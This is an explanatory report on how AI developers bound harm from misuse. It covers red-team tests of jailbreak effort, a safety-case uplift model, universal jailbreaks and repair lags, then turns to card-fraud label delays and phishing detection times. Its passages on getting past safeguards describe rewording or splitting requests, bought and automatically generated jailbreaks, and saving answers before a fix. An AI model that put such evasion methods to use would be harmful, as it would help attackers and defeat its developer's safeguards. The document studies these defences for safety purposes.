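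Competitors can also narrow the gap through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the copy, and Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects.

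If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's rules say it may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out, because the more danger a rival has already created, the easier it is to argue that another poorly guarded model adds little risk.

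Keeping a model from the public also concentrates its power in the company that holds it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now had powerful exploits for unknown flaws in almost every well-known software project. Platformer added that the incentive to steal the model's weights had increased sharply. Giving defenders access reduces the first problem as they repair the flaws, but it doesn't prevent theft. A thief could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and without being banned.

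## The case for accepting a delay only if its harm is bounded in advance

Safeguards sometimes fail, so a developer that releases a dangerous model has to consider how long a failure might last. Under the middle position, it must also show in advance that the resulting harm would be limited. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might do this. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

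A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer's AI assistant could, without safeguards, give an amateur real help in causing large-scale harm. Since the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, *T*, which might be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year.

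### Measuring the effort of getting past the safeguards

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its defences every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found.

To test this, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of an attack. A *red team*, a group hired to attack the system, then tries to get the requests answered. Its members can reword a request, split it into parts, use other AI models or buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a real attacker could. They earn more for succeeding and own no shares in the developer, since someone who profits from the release has a reason to hold back. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests they got answered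 after a given time.

The developer tests bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system only flags when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team sets the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods the testers can't use. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates from them to estimate how long real attackers would need.

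### Turning effort into expected harm

Extra effort prevents harm only if it makes some attackers give up or fail. Clymer and colleagues use an *uplift model* to estimate how many would, which requires two more inputs. The *time-cost curve* gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of work. The *willingness-to-pay distribution* describes how much time different people would spend on an attempt.

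Safeguards stretch the time-cost curve by adding the time an attacker spends evading them. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to the unprotected assistant, getting *r* answers takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time estimated from the red team's results. An attacker who gets *r* answers is as likely to succeed as before, but some attackers will have given up by then.

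The expected harm per year is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The chance of success after time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how the time people are willing to spend is distributed. The developer calculates *R* for the assistant with its safeguards, then subtracts *R* for a world without the assistant, since some attacks would succeed anyway. The difference is the assistant's uplift. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

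In this invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. An attempt has a 4% chance of success if the person works on it long enough, and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Days of work needed | People who would work that long | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1.25% | 0.05% | 50 units |
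| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 25% | 1% | 1,000 units |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 100 units |

The safeguards leave the attack possible but add 90 days of work, enough that nine-tenths of the attackers who would otherwise persist give up. The assistant adds 50 units of harm a year with safeguards and 950 without them, not counting the 50 units that would occur anyway.

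### What the developer commits to

An estimate made before release can go out of date, because far more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. The developer therefore follows three policies:

- It tests the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- It keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the model is in use, and lets the red team search for months at a time.
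- If the tests predict that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month, by restricting access to the model if necessary.

Continuous testing is the main advantage over waiting for misuse, because a tester may find a gap before an attacker does. A developer that only watches its traffic learns about a gap when an attacker uses it.

The argument depends on the developer acting within the month, and on its estimates bounding the harm if every safeguard suddenly fails for that long. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need, and different threats may allow more or less time. They are not entirely consistent about when the month begins, which matters a great deal because it determines whether the month includes the detection lag. Their main claim counts from the moment the developer identifies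 a rising risk, but a footnote says that the period must also cover the time needed to notice it.

A simulation of a sudden collapse in safeguards tests whether a month is short enough. Attackers begin at random times, and on a chosen day somebody releases a *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes the model answer almost any question. From then on, all attackers progress as fast as they would with the unprotected assistant. In this example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare. That margin depends on the example's settings, so it isn't evidence about any real model.

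### The cost of a month without safeguards

In the invented figures, misuse does 100 units of harm in a year with working safeguards and 1,000 in a year without them. If the safeguards fail completely for one month, misuse does about 83 units of harm in that month, a twelfth of 1,000, and the total for the year is 175. If they fail for only a week, it does about 19 units in that week, and the total is 117.

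Suppose the developer has set a limit of 100 units of added harm a year. The assistant adds 50 units in an ordinary year, which leaves 50 for failures. Each day of complete failure adds about 2.5 units, so the safeguards can be down for about 20 days a year. A developer that needs a month to respond would have to strengthen its safeguards, learn to respond faster or offer the model to fewer people.

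This calculation assumes that harm reaches its full rate on the first day of the failure and returns to normal on the day of the repair. The simulation models the start more realistically, since attackers need time to use what they learn. But the calculation would greatly understate the harm from attacks that do most of their damage at once.

### Anthropic's own argument about delay

Anthropic made a similar argument about a real system in its May 2025 *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, which covers the safeguards that stop its models from helping people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's policy required it to find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough to prevent the overall system from meaningfully increasing" an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This limits the delay but doesn't put a number on it. Anthropic said that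 nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about this risk, so it argued mainly in words.

It expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It also expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Such an attacker would keep losing access to help before finishing the project.

The evidence came partly from a public contest to get past an earlier version of the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none needed less than an estimated 33. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's.

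Four successes out of 339 is a strong result, but 50 hours is just over six eight-hour days. In the invented example, adding six days to a 60-day project would deter few people. The safeguards would have to delay real attackers much longer, either because amateurs are slower than the contest's winners or because Anthropic keeps fixing the weaknesses they find. The company therefore relies heavily on quick repairs. It can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, though a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix.

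Anthropic also promised to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument. It listed stronger classifiers, larger rewards for reporting jailbreaks and better infrastructure as examples of possible responses, not as commitments. It didn't list withdrawing the model. Clymer and colleagues rely on that kind of last resort, because restricting access ends a failure that engineers can't fix in time.

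Anthropic has kept this approach. Its February 2026 risk report has a section on how often effective universal jailbreaks are available and how the company deals with them. OpenAI has taken up safety cases for a different purpose, the training of new models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

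British guidance recommends less than a full calculation. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that outsiders gather or check the evidence. In May 2025, the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presented the new safety case as one way to connect such evidence to a decision about release, "though not the only pathway". A developer could instead show that its model lacks the dangerous ability, or society could reduce the damage by protecting critical infrastructure.

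### How reliable the limit is

Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage a successful one would do and how long people would persist. In the invented example, the length of failure that can be accepted depends heavily on these estimates. If 150 people a year try instead of 100, the same limit allows about one week of failure instead of 20 days, and if 200 try, it allows none. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing the most cautious value for every parameter could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

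Experts often have little data. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for rarely measuring what motivated people could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search. Without that baseline, the developer can't reliably estimate how much the AI adds. Estimates for hacking have similar problems. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published risk models explain how AI hacking abilities might lead to harm. Its own risk model considers attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and draws on past cases and a pilot survey of experts.

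These weaknesses make the exact result unreliable, but a developer can still use the calculation to see which assumptions matter most. A developer that refuses to estimate the number of attackers still accepts the risk they pose when it releases the model.

The number of attackers may also grow during a failure. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak makes existing attempts easier but doesn't attract new ones. This seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. In the economic model in RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, falling costs steadily increase the number of actors with a reason to acquire a dangerous capability.

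#### Attackers who aren't novices

The example covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer must separately show that its assistant adds no serious risk in any other way. That would be hard to do for specialists like the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases.

Novices can also use experts' techniques. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a technique from February 2026 that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a novice obtains such a tool, the hours that human testers spent are a poor guide to how long the novice will need. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers use any jailbreak that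 a novice could find or buy, but the developer still has to update its estimates as soon as a new tool appears.

Experts may also overlook a whole route to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 10% on its procedures for incorporating risks discovered after release. It recommended that the developer reconsider its other risk estimates at any sign of a new risk.

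#### Answers saved before the repair

Attackers keep whatever answers they received before the repair. The example safety case deals with this by assuming that a novice can use only a limited number of answers a day. In its illustration, experts put the number at three. Under that assumption, an attacker who finds a jailbreak would gain little before the next daily update.

But an attacker can ask for everything at once and read it later. Suppose 25 of the 100 invented attempts are under way when the safeguards fail for a week, and all 25 people find the jailbreak and save every answer they need. If each then has a 1% chance of success, the expected harm is 250 units, compared with 19 for the week in the simple calculation. This is a deliberately bad case, since few attackers would learn of the jailbreak in time or know all their questions in advance.

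Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might obtain a useful plan quickly and carry it out over a longer period without the model. It left such threats out of its main analysis because it thought that people with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice than from an initial plan. This is plausible for laboratory work, where unexpected problems keep arising, but less convincing for finished malware.

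Clymer and colleagues say their method is difficult to apply when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. They also think a developer probably couldn't respond in time to much faster threats, which they leave for future research.

#### Failures that nobody notices

A promise to act within a month of noticing a failure doesn't limit the harm from a failure that goes unnoticed. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of noticing a complete failure and fixing it within a month, but otherwise the failure lasts a year. The expected harm is 175 units, and 100 of those come from the 10% chance that the developer misses the failure. Cutting the repair time from a month to a week would only lower the expected harm to about 117 units.

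Safeguards can fail for far longer than any of the delays in Anthropic's argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap of roughly eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. These were contractors rather than the public, which probably made misuse much less likely, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how many were harmful. Testing how well the classifiers worked wouldn't have revealed that they weren't running on this traffic, so a developer also needs to check that its safeguards are switched on everywhere people can use the model.

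#### Who enforces the limit

In the example, the main evidence that the developer will act in time is its own policy. Acting may mean withdrawing a profitable product while competitors keep selling theirs. In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic separated the plans it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone.

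An outside body could choose the limit, check the calculation and enforce the deadline. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was authorised to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps to address, including the definition of acceptable risk, independent verification, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, but the institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

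### Four questions that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement between the three positions is about four questions. In the invented example, a month of failure causes 83 units of harm, and the answer to each question changes that figure.

- How long is the lag? At a constant rate, harm grows in proportion to the length of the failure. If developers reliably find and stop misuse within days, releasing and responding may be enough. If they can't say how long they take, they can't calculate a limit either.
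- How early does the damage fall? The 83 units are spread evenly over the month. If attackers do most of their damage on the first day, a developer that responds in a week instead of a month prevents little of it, and blocking in advance becomes much more valuable.
- Do blocks hold? The calculation assumes that the repair restores the safeguards completely. If banned users return with new accounts, or another jailbreak replaces the old one, the harm continues after the developer believes it has solved the problem.
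- Can the harm be undone? If the units are stolen money and banks recover 80% of it for the victims, the lasting loss from the month is about 17 units instead of 83. If the units are deaths, no later remedy reduces them. The acceptable limit may then be so low that no realistic response is fast enough, in which case supporters of the middle position would also have to insist on blocking before the first harm.

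## How late the evidence of fraud arrives, and how detectors decay meanwhile

Card fraud offers better data on detection lag than AI misuse does. Cardholders read their statements and dispute payments they did not make, so a bank eventually learns of much of the fraud its detectors missed. Researchers have used these disputes to study how long banks take to learn which payments were fraudulent, and how much worse a detector becomes in the meantime.

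### How a card-fraud detector learns

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system based on the one their industrial partner runs. The payment terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the balance. Simple rules then refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. These rules have to be fast, and they have to be rarely wrong because a mistake turns away a genuine customer.

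Simple rules block some payments at the point of use, and every payment that passes them goes through. More elaborate rules and a statistical model also compare each payment with the cardholder's earlier purchases and score how likely it is to be fraud, but only after it has gone through. Investigators then take the most suspicious payments, telephone the cardholders and block any card that a criminal has used.

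The investigators' verdicts reach the model within a day, but they cover only a tiny fraction of payments. Most other labels depend on the cardholders. If a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank learns that it was probably fraud. If nobody complains within a set number of days, the bank treats the payment as genuine. A fraudulent payment that both the system and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

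### Why a few fresh labels are worth more than millions of old ones

An earlier paper by the same team, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015), tested how best to combine the two kinds of label. The data covered 21.8 million payments by European cardholders over 136 days from September 2013, and another 7.6 million over 44 days from August 2014. About one payment in 500 was fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day and that all the remaining labels arrived after seven days.

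The researchers trained one model on the labels from investigations and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two models' estimates of the probability of fraud. If they had trained a single model on everything, as is usual, the investigators' labels would have had little influence, because a week of investigations yields only 700 labels, compared with roughly 2.5 million delayed labels from the 16 days before. The two sets also cover different payments. Often more than half of the payments that investigators check are fraudulent, because the fraud detector picked them for looking suspicious, while the delayed labels cover ordinary shopping as well.

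| Labels used in training | Alerts that were really fraud, 2013 data | Alerts that were really fraud, 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both, pooled in one model | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Both, in separate models | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Keeping recent verdicts separate from older labels gave investigators 10 to 13 more real frauds in every 100 alerts. Even the model trained on only 700 recent verdicts did better than the one trained on millions of older labels.

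The best system still left most fraud for the cardholders to find. The 2013 data contain about 304 fraudulent payments a day, so 70 correct alerts covered less than a quarter of them. Even if every alert had been correct, they would have covered only a third, because the investigators could check no more than 100 a day. In practice the investigators would find somewhat more fraud than the alerts flag, since they also check the other recent payments on any card they block.

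The 2017 paper extended the second set of data to 54.8 million payments over almost ten months. In this larger set, training separately on investigators' verdicts raised the share of correct alerts from 61% to 77%. The researchers also built an idealized model that received the correct label for every payment immediately. Its alerts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 57% for a similar model whose labels were a week old, so a week's delay meant about six fewer frauds caught per 100 alerts. The idealized model still did much worse than the real system that used investigators' verdicts separately. Much of that system's benefit must therefore come from concentrating on suspicious cases, and only part from having newer labels.

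In another test, the labels arrived after 15 days. A model trained once and never updated found an average of 23 cards used by criminals among the 100 investigated each day. Retraining daily on the delayed labels raised the average only to 24, while a system that also used investigators' verdicts found 38.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined months from different years to test the effect of a sudden change. When September 2014 directly followed October 2013, the share of correct alerts fell from 76% to 39% for the pooled model and from 79% to 59% for the separate models. In another of these experiments, both systems improved after the join, so a change in the data does not always hurt a detector. Changes in honest customers' behavior can also reduce performance. It dropped in December 2013, which the researchers attribute to the way people shop before Christmas.

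### From a few days to six months

Seven days was an assumption, and other estimates of label latency in payments vary enormously:

- At online retailers, investigations take minutes to days and fraud notices from card issuers take days to weeks, according to Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, who work at Booking.com.
- At the French banking group BPCE, staff identify most accounts that receive fraudulent transfers within a few days, and label the rest genuine after 30 days. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*.
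- *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 30 to 180 days for fraud in general.
- *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more to evaluate it.

A bank can detect a new fraud scheme from the earliest customer complaints, but it needs the latest ones to measure how much its detector is missing. Much of the disagreement comes from not separating the two. Suppose a new kind of fraud begins on 1 March. A few customers complain within the week, and an investigator can write a rule against it straight away. Tax and colleagues describe such rules as a stopgap until the model has learned the new pattern. But the bank can't tell whether its detector caught 90% of March's fraud or only 50% until the slower customers have complained, which could take until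 the end of July.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) points out that investigators have time for only some cases, so even the late labels are incomplete. Phua, Lee and colleagues observed in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) that if nobody can yet tell a new kind of fraud from ordinary business, it continues until the labels arrive.

### Six months without an update

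In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at the payment network Mastercard measured what can happen to a detector during a long wait for fraud labels. They put the delay at one to six months, but they took that range from a software vendor's article and did not measure it. Using nine months of data from large card issuers, they trained a fraud model on the first two months, froze it, and followed its performance over the last six.

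| | Card transactions | Card accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Records per month | More than 3 million | About 5 million |
| Share that was fraudulent | 0.42% of approved payments | 0.91% |
| Change in the share of fraud value caught, month 1 to month 6 | −55.6% | −32.4% |
| Change in the number of false positives | +201% | +173% |
| New monitor raised the alarm | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Other methods raised the alarm | Months 5 to 6 | Months 5 to 6 |

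If the transaction model had caught $60 of every $100 in attempted fraud in the first month (an invented starting point, since the paper gives only the change), it would have caught about $27 in the sixth. Losses would have risen from $40 to $73, while three times as many honest payments were flagged.

The monitor is a second, more complex model that learns to predict when the fraud model is wrong. It raises an alarm if its predictions imply that the share of fraud value caught has fallen, or that false positives have risen, by more than a quarter. The rival methods look for changes in the incoming data or in the fraud model's confidence. The new monitor was at least a month faster than all of them, but its estimates were rough. It put the fall in fraud value caught at 34.1% for transactions (the true figure was 55.6%) and 51.3% for accounts (the true figure was 32.4%).

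The monitor also needs its own labels. Sethi and colleagues trained it on the third month of data, and it raised its alarm in the seventh. If labels took six months to arrive, those for the third month would have been complete only when the data ended, too late to train the monitor before the alarm. If they took one month, the bank could have measured the decline directly soon after the alarm. The monitor is most useful when the delay is somewhere between the two.

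These results show how badly a detector can decay, but they are weak evidence of how fast detectors usually decay. Both datasets are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the work, and the researchers' employer has an interest in better monitoring. Two months of training data is not much. The false positives are also reported as counts, which rise when fraud and traffic rise, and the monitor's own estimates suggest that this happened. False alarms on transactions rose by an estimated 170%, but false alarms per fraud caught rose by only 56%, which implies that the model was also catching about 70% more frauds. Nobody retrained the model in those six months, whereas Tax and colleagues observe that online retailers have the computing power to retrain theirs every day.

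The French bank's data show a much milder decline. Amekoe and colleagues trained a model on three months of data from late 2021 and left it unchanged from January to August 2022. They scored it by how well it ranked fraudulent accounts above honest ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing scores less than 0.1. The unchanged model scored 15.7 in January and 22.6 in August, and averaged 19.9. A model retrained every month on the latest three months of data averaged 23.4, while one retrained on only the latest month averaged 19.2, slightly worse than no retraining.

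In March the frozen model did best, perhaps because an old scheme had come back. Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters retry old attacks to see whether the defences still work. The French researchers were predicting which newly added accounts would receive stolen money, a different task with a different measure, so their figures can't be compared directly with Mastercard's. But together the studies rule out a single rate of decay, which depends on how quickly the people a detector is meant to catch change their methods and on how much of the past its training data covered.

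### Why yesterday's labels cannot vouch for today's detector

A bank that doesn't yet know which recent payments were fraudulent can still watch for changes in its payments, such as larger amounts or unfamiliar merchants. This reveals a new kind of fraud only if the fraud changes how the payments look. If criminals start making purchases that resemble everyone else's, the bank sees no change in the data, even though an ordinary-looking payment is now more likely to be fraudulent.

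Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no analysis of past data can close this gap by itself. Imagine two banks with identical records up to this morning, where every payment the system approves today is genuine at one bank and fraudulent at the other. Any method of deciding from those records gives both banks the same answer, which is badly wrong for one of them. A bank can guarantee today's error rate only if it also assumes a limit on how fast fraud can change.

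Deng's remedy is to have investigators check a random sample of payments, including ones that look harmless, and to add a margin for the age of the results. The system may approve a group of payments automatically only if

*U* + *L* × *A* ≤ α

where *U* is a cautious estimate of the fraud rate from the random checks, *L* is the fastest increase the bank thinks possible, *A* is the average age of the labels and α is the highest fraud rate it will accept. Say the bank accepts 1%, the checks give 0.6%, and the bank assumes that fraud can increase by 0.1 percentage points a week. With labels three weeks old the total is 0.9%, and the system may go on approving payments. With labels six weeks old it is 1.2%, and people have to review them.

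This takes a lot of labour. In simulations on three public datasets, Deng found that the method could automate 67% to 84% of decisions if fraud did not change, but reviewers still had to examine between 24% and 46% of the cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that investigators would cooperate, because checking random, probably honest payments would take time away from suspicious ones.

The proof applies equally to an AI developer that promises to keep the harm from misuse below a limit. In the previous section's example safety case, the developer tests safeguards continually for this reason, but between tests the case too relies on an assumption about how quickly attackers improve.

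### Payments that never receive a label

When a bank refuses a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent, because there is no charge for anyone to dispute. In the Mastercard transaction data, the card issuer had declined about half of all transactions, so the fraud rate of 0.42% covers only the rest.

Companies often count their refusals as confirmed fraud when they train the next model. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested the effect on more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a series of models, labelling the applications that earlier models had rejected as fraud. Each new model therefore learned to reject people who resembled the honest applicants rejected before. Each model was set to reject 5% of honest applicants, as measured by the labels the bank would have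 had. But the last model actually rejected about 30% of honest older applicants, up from 8% at the start. The bank would not have noticed, because the labels it used to check the model contained the same mistakes.

Correcting for the missing cases by calculation is difficult. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard method that gives less weight to the kinds of payment investigators check most often. The method made the alerts less accurate, because those payments are also the most likely to be fraud.

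The dependable solution is a control group. The company approves a small random share of payments whatever the model's score, then waits to see which ones customers dispute. This gives unbiased labels, but the company has to let some fraud through on purpose. Tax and colleagues discuss cheaper versions that favour payments where a mistake would cost little or where the model's prediction is especially uncertain.

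### Whether AI developers find out sooner or later than banks

A cardholder who notices a missing $200 has good reason to complain and knows which bank to call. The victim in the hypothetical romance scam knows only that someone she met online has taken her money. She probably doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the messages, and even if she guesses, she can't tell which company runs it. Anthropic accepts reports from users, but the Claude user in such a case is the swindler. Labels therefore take longer to arrive than in card fraud, and for many victims the developer never receives one.

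The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which only 22,364, about one in 45, referred to AI, PPC Land reported. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Perhaps most of the criminals did not use AI, or perhaps most of their victims could not tell. The FBI said that its figures for AI might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A complaint to the FBI also helps the developer detect misuse sooner only if someone traces it to an account and passes it on.

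When misuse is obvious from the text, however, conversation logs can let an AI developer detect it faster than any bank detects fraud. A bank has little more than an amount, a merchant, a time and a card's history, and the first fraudulent payment it sees is already a loss. An AI developer may see the plan before anyone loses money, as it could in the first four days of the invented scam.

Evidence of AI misuse that looks innocent is likely to arrive later than evidence of payment fraud. When a bank's model misjudges a payment, the cardholder's complaint usually corrects the mistake within weeks or months. An AI developer whose classifier takes a swindler's letter for a sincere one may never receive a complaint, so the delay has no upper limit.

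An AI developer also learns less from a lack of complaints than a bank does. A payment that nobody has disputed after a month or two is probably genuine, so banks obtain millions of labels for honest purchases and can later work out how much fraud they missed. A conversation that nobody has complained about could be either legitimate use or misuse. This makes detection delays look shorter than they are, although it does not delay any particular discovery. If a developer recognises half of all operations after ten days and never finds the rest, its published cases will show an average lag of ten days.

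It can also take longer to decide whether someone has misused AI than whether a card payment was fraudulent. A cardholder can usually say whether she made the payment, but asking the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's biology cases what the work was for would have settled very little, because the research could serve defence or attack.

Blocking destroys less evidence in AI than in payments. A refused request stays in the developer's records, where a reviewer can read it and judge what the user wanted, though not what they would have done with the answer. The developer can keep learning about new methods while blocking them, and so detect the next attempt sooner. A bank can also afford to let a few stolen cards through as a control group, and a developer could do the same with suspected spam, but nobody would answer a random sample of requests for help with a pathogen to see which users meant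 harm. So for the most serious misuse, developers have to train and test their classifiers mostly on artificial examples, and they have little way of knowing how far real attempts have drifted from them.

Developers also risk the mistake that Pombal and colleagues demonstrated, because a ban resembles a refused payment. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. At about 63,000 bans a day, spending three minutes on each would take some 400 full-time reviewers, so automated systems probably decided most cases. Unless someone checks a good share of them, a detector trained on past bans will partly learn to repeat earlier detectors' errors.

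Appeals correct some of these errors, but they reveal only people the company banned wrongly. Deng's random checks could also find some of the swindlers it missed. If one conversation in a thousand is abusive, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten abusive ones and take a reviewer 500 hours to read. That would give a rough first estimate of how much the detectors miss. To find operations like the romance scam, the company would need to sample whole accounts, which would take reviewers much longer.

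## How much of the damage falls in the first wave of an attack

Some of the best data on how early in an attack the harm occurs comes from phishing. A phishing site imitates a company's website to trick people into entering passwords or card details, and researchers have recorded when victims arrive.

### Hour by hour at a phishing site

Many phishing sites load logos and other files from the company they imitate, or send victims to its real website afterwards. Either way, the company's servers receive a request that reveals the fake page's address. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the requests of this kind that a large financial company, which phishers often imitated, received from October 2018 to September 2019.

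The researchers' data covered 404,628 phishing addresses and included 4.8 million visits by people the company could recognise as its customers, for example from a cookie left by an earlier visit to the real site. They call these visitors victims, although many probably typed nothing in. To time the attacks, they used only customers whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for fraud.

| Average time before or after detection | What happens |
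|---|---|
| 9 hours 42 minutes before | Somebody other than a victim visits the site, probably the attacker testing it |
| 8 hours 44 minutes before | The first victim arrives |
| 0 | The address appears on a list of known phishing sites |
| 1 hour after | Browser warnings have cut the site's success rate to 72% of its earlier level |
| 2 hours after | The success rate is down to 44% of its earlier level |
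| 7 hours after | The success rate is down to 10% or less |
| 12 hours 26 minutes after | The last victim arrives |

The sites had already lured about 63% of their victims by the time they were detected. Faster browser warnings could have protected only the remaining 37% or so. Protecting the others would have required finding the sites sooner, and victims' reports were too slow for that, since the first report from a recipient came an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign's first email.

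These times describe only sites that somebody eventually found, so the true average lag is probably longer. They also come only from sites imitating a single brand, and the method could cover only about 39% of the known phishing hosts (named web servers) that did so.

More recent research covers many more brands but measures only what happens after detection. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) checked 286,237 reported phishing addresses every half hour. Half of the sites were offline within 5.5 hours of being reported, but the average was 54 hours because a minority stayed up for weeks. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, flagged only 18.4% of the addresses, and most of those only after the site had gone offline.

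That looks much worse than the older finding that warnings stopped nearly all successful thefts within seven hours. But Lee and colleagues counted every address equally, however many people visited it, so their figures don't show how many victims the warnings missed. They also dismiss as minimal the time before a site is reported, citing the older study, but that study found that most victims arrive during that time.

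*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of the internet domains that phishers use, measures detection time from an earlier point, when the domain was registered. The median was 16.3 days when phishers registered the domain themselves and 86 days when they hijacked someone else's. Both figures include any time before the phishing began, so neither is a detection lag in the sense used here. A phisher may leave a new domain unused for two weeks, and a hijacked one may have hosted a legitimate business for years.

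### A few campaigns with most of the victims

The average attack in the 2018–2019 data lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, but that figure counts each web address as a separate attack, and attackers often run many addresses on one domain. When Oest and colleagues grouped the addresses by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.6 days. The largest 10% of these campaigns accounted for 89.13% of customer visits, and the largest 5% for 77.79%.

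Even the largest campaigns differed enormously in length:

| Rank by customer visits | Length in days | Customer visits | Visits per day | Addresses reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 | 145,306 | 560 | 41 |
| 2 | 27 | 115,616 | 4,329 | 41 |
| 4 | 4 | 82,636 | 20,487 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 49,627 | 49,627 | 8 |
| 17 | 145 | 30,853 | 213 | 90 |

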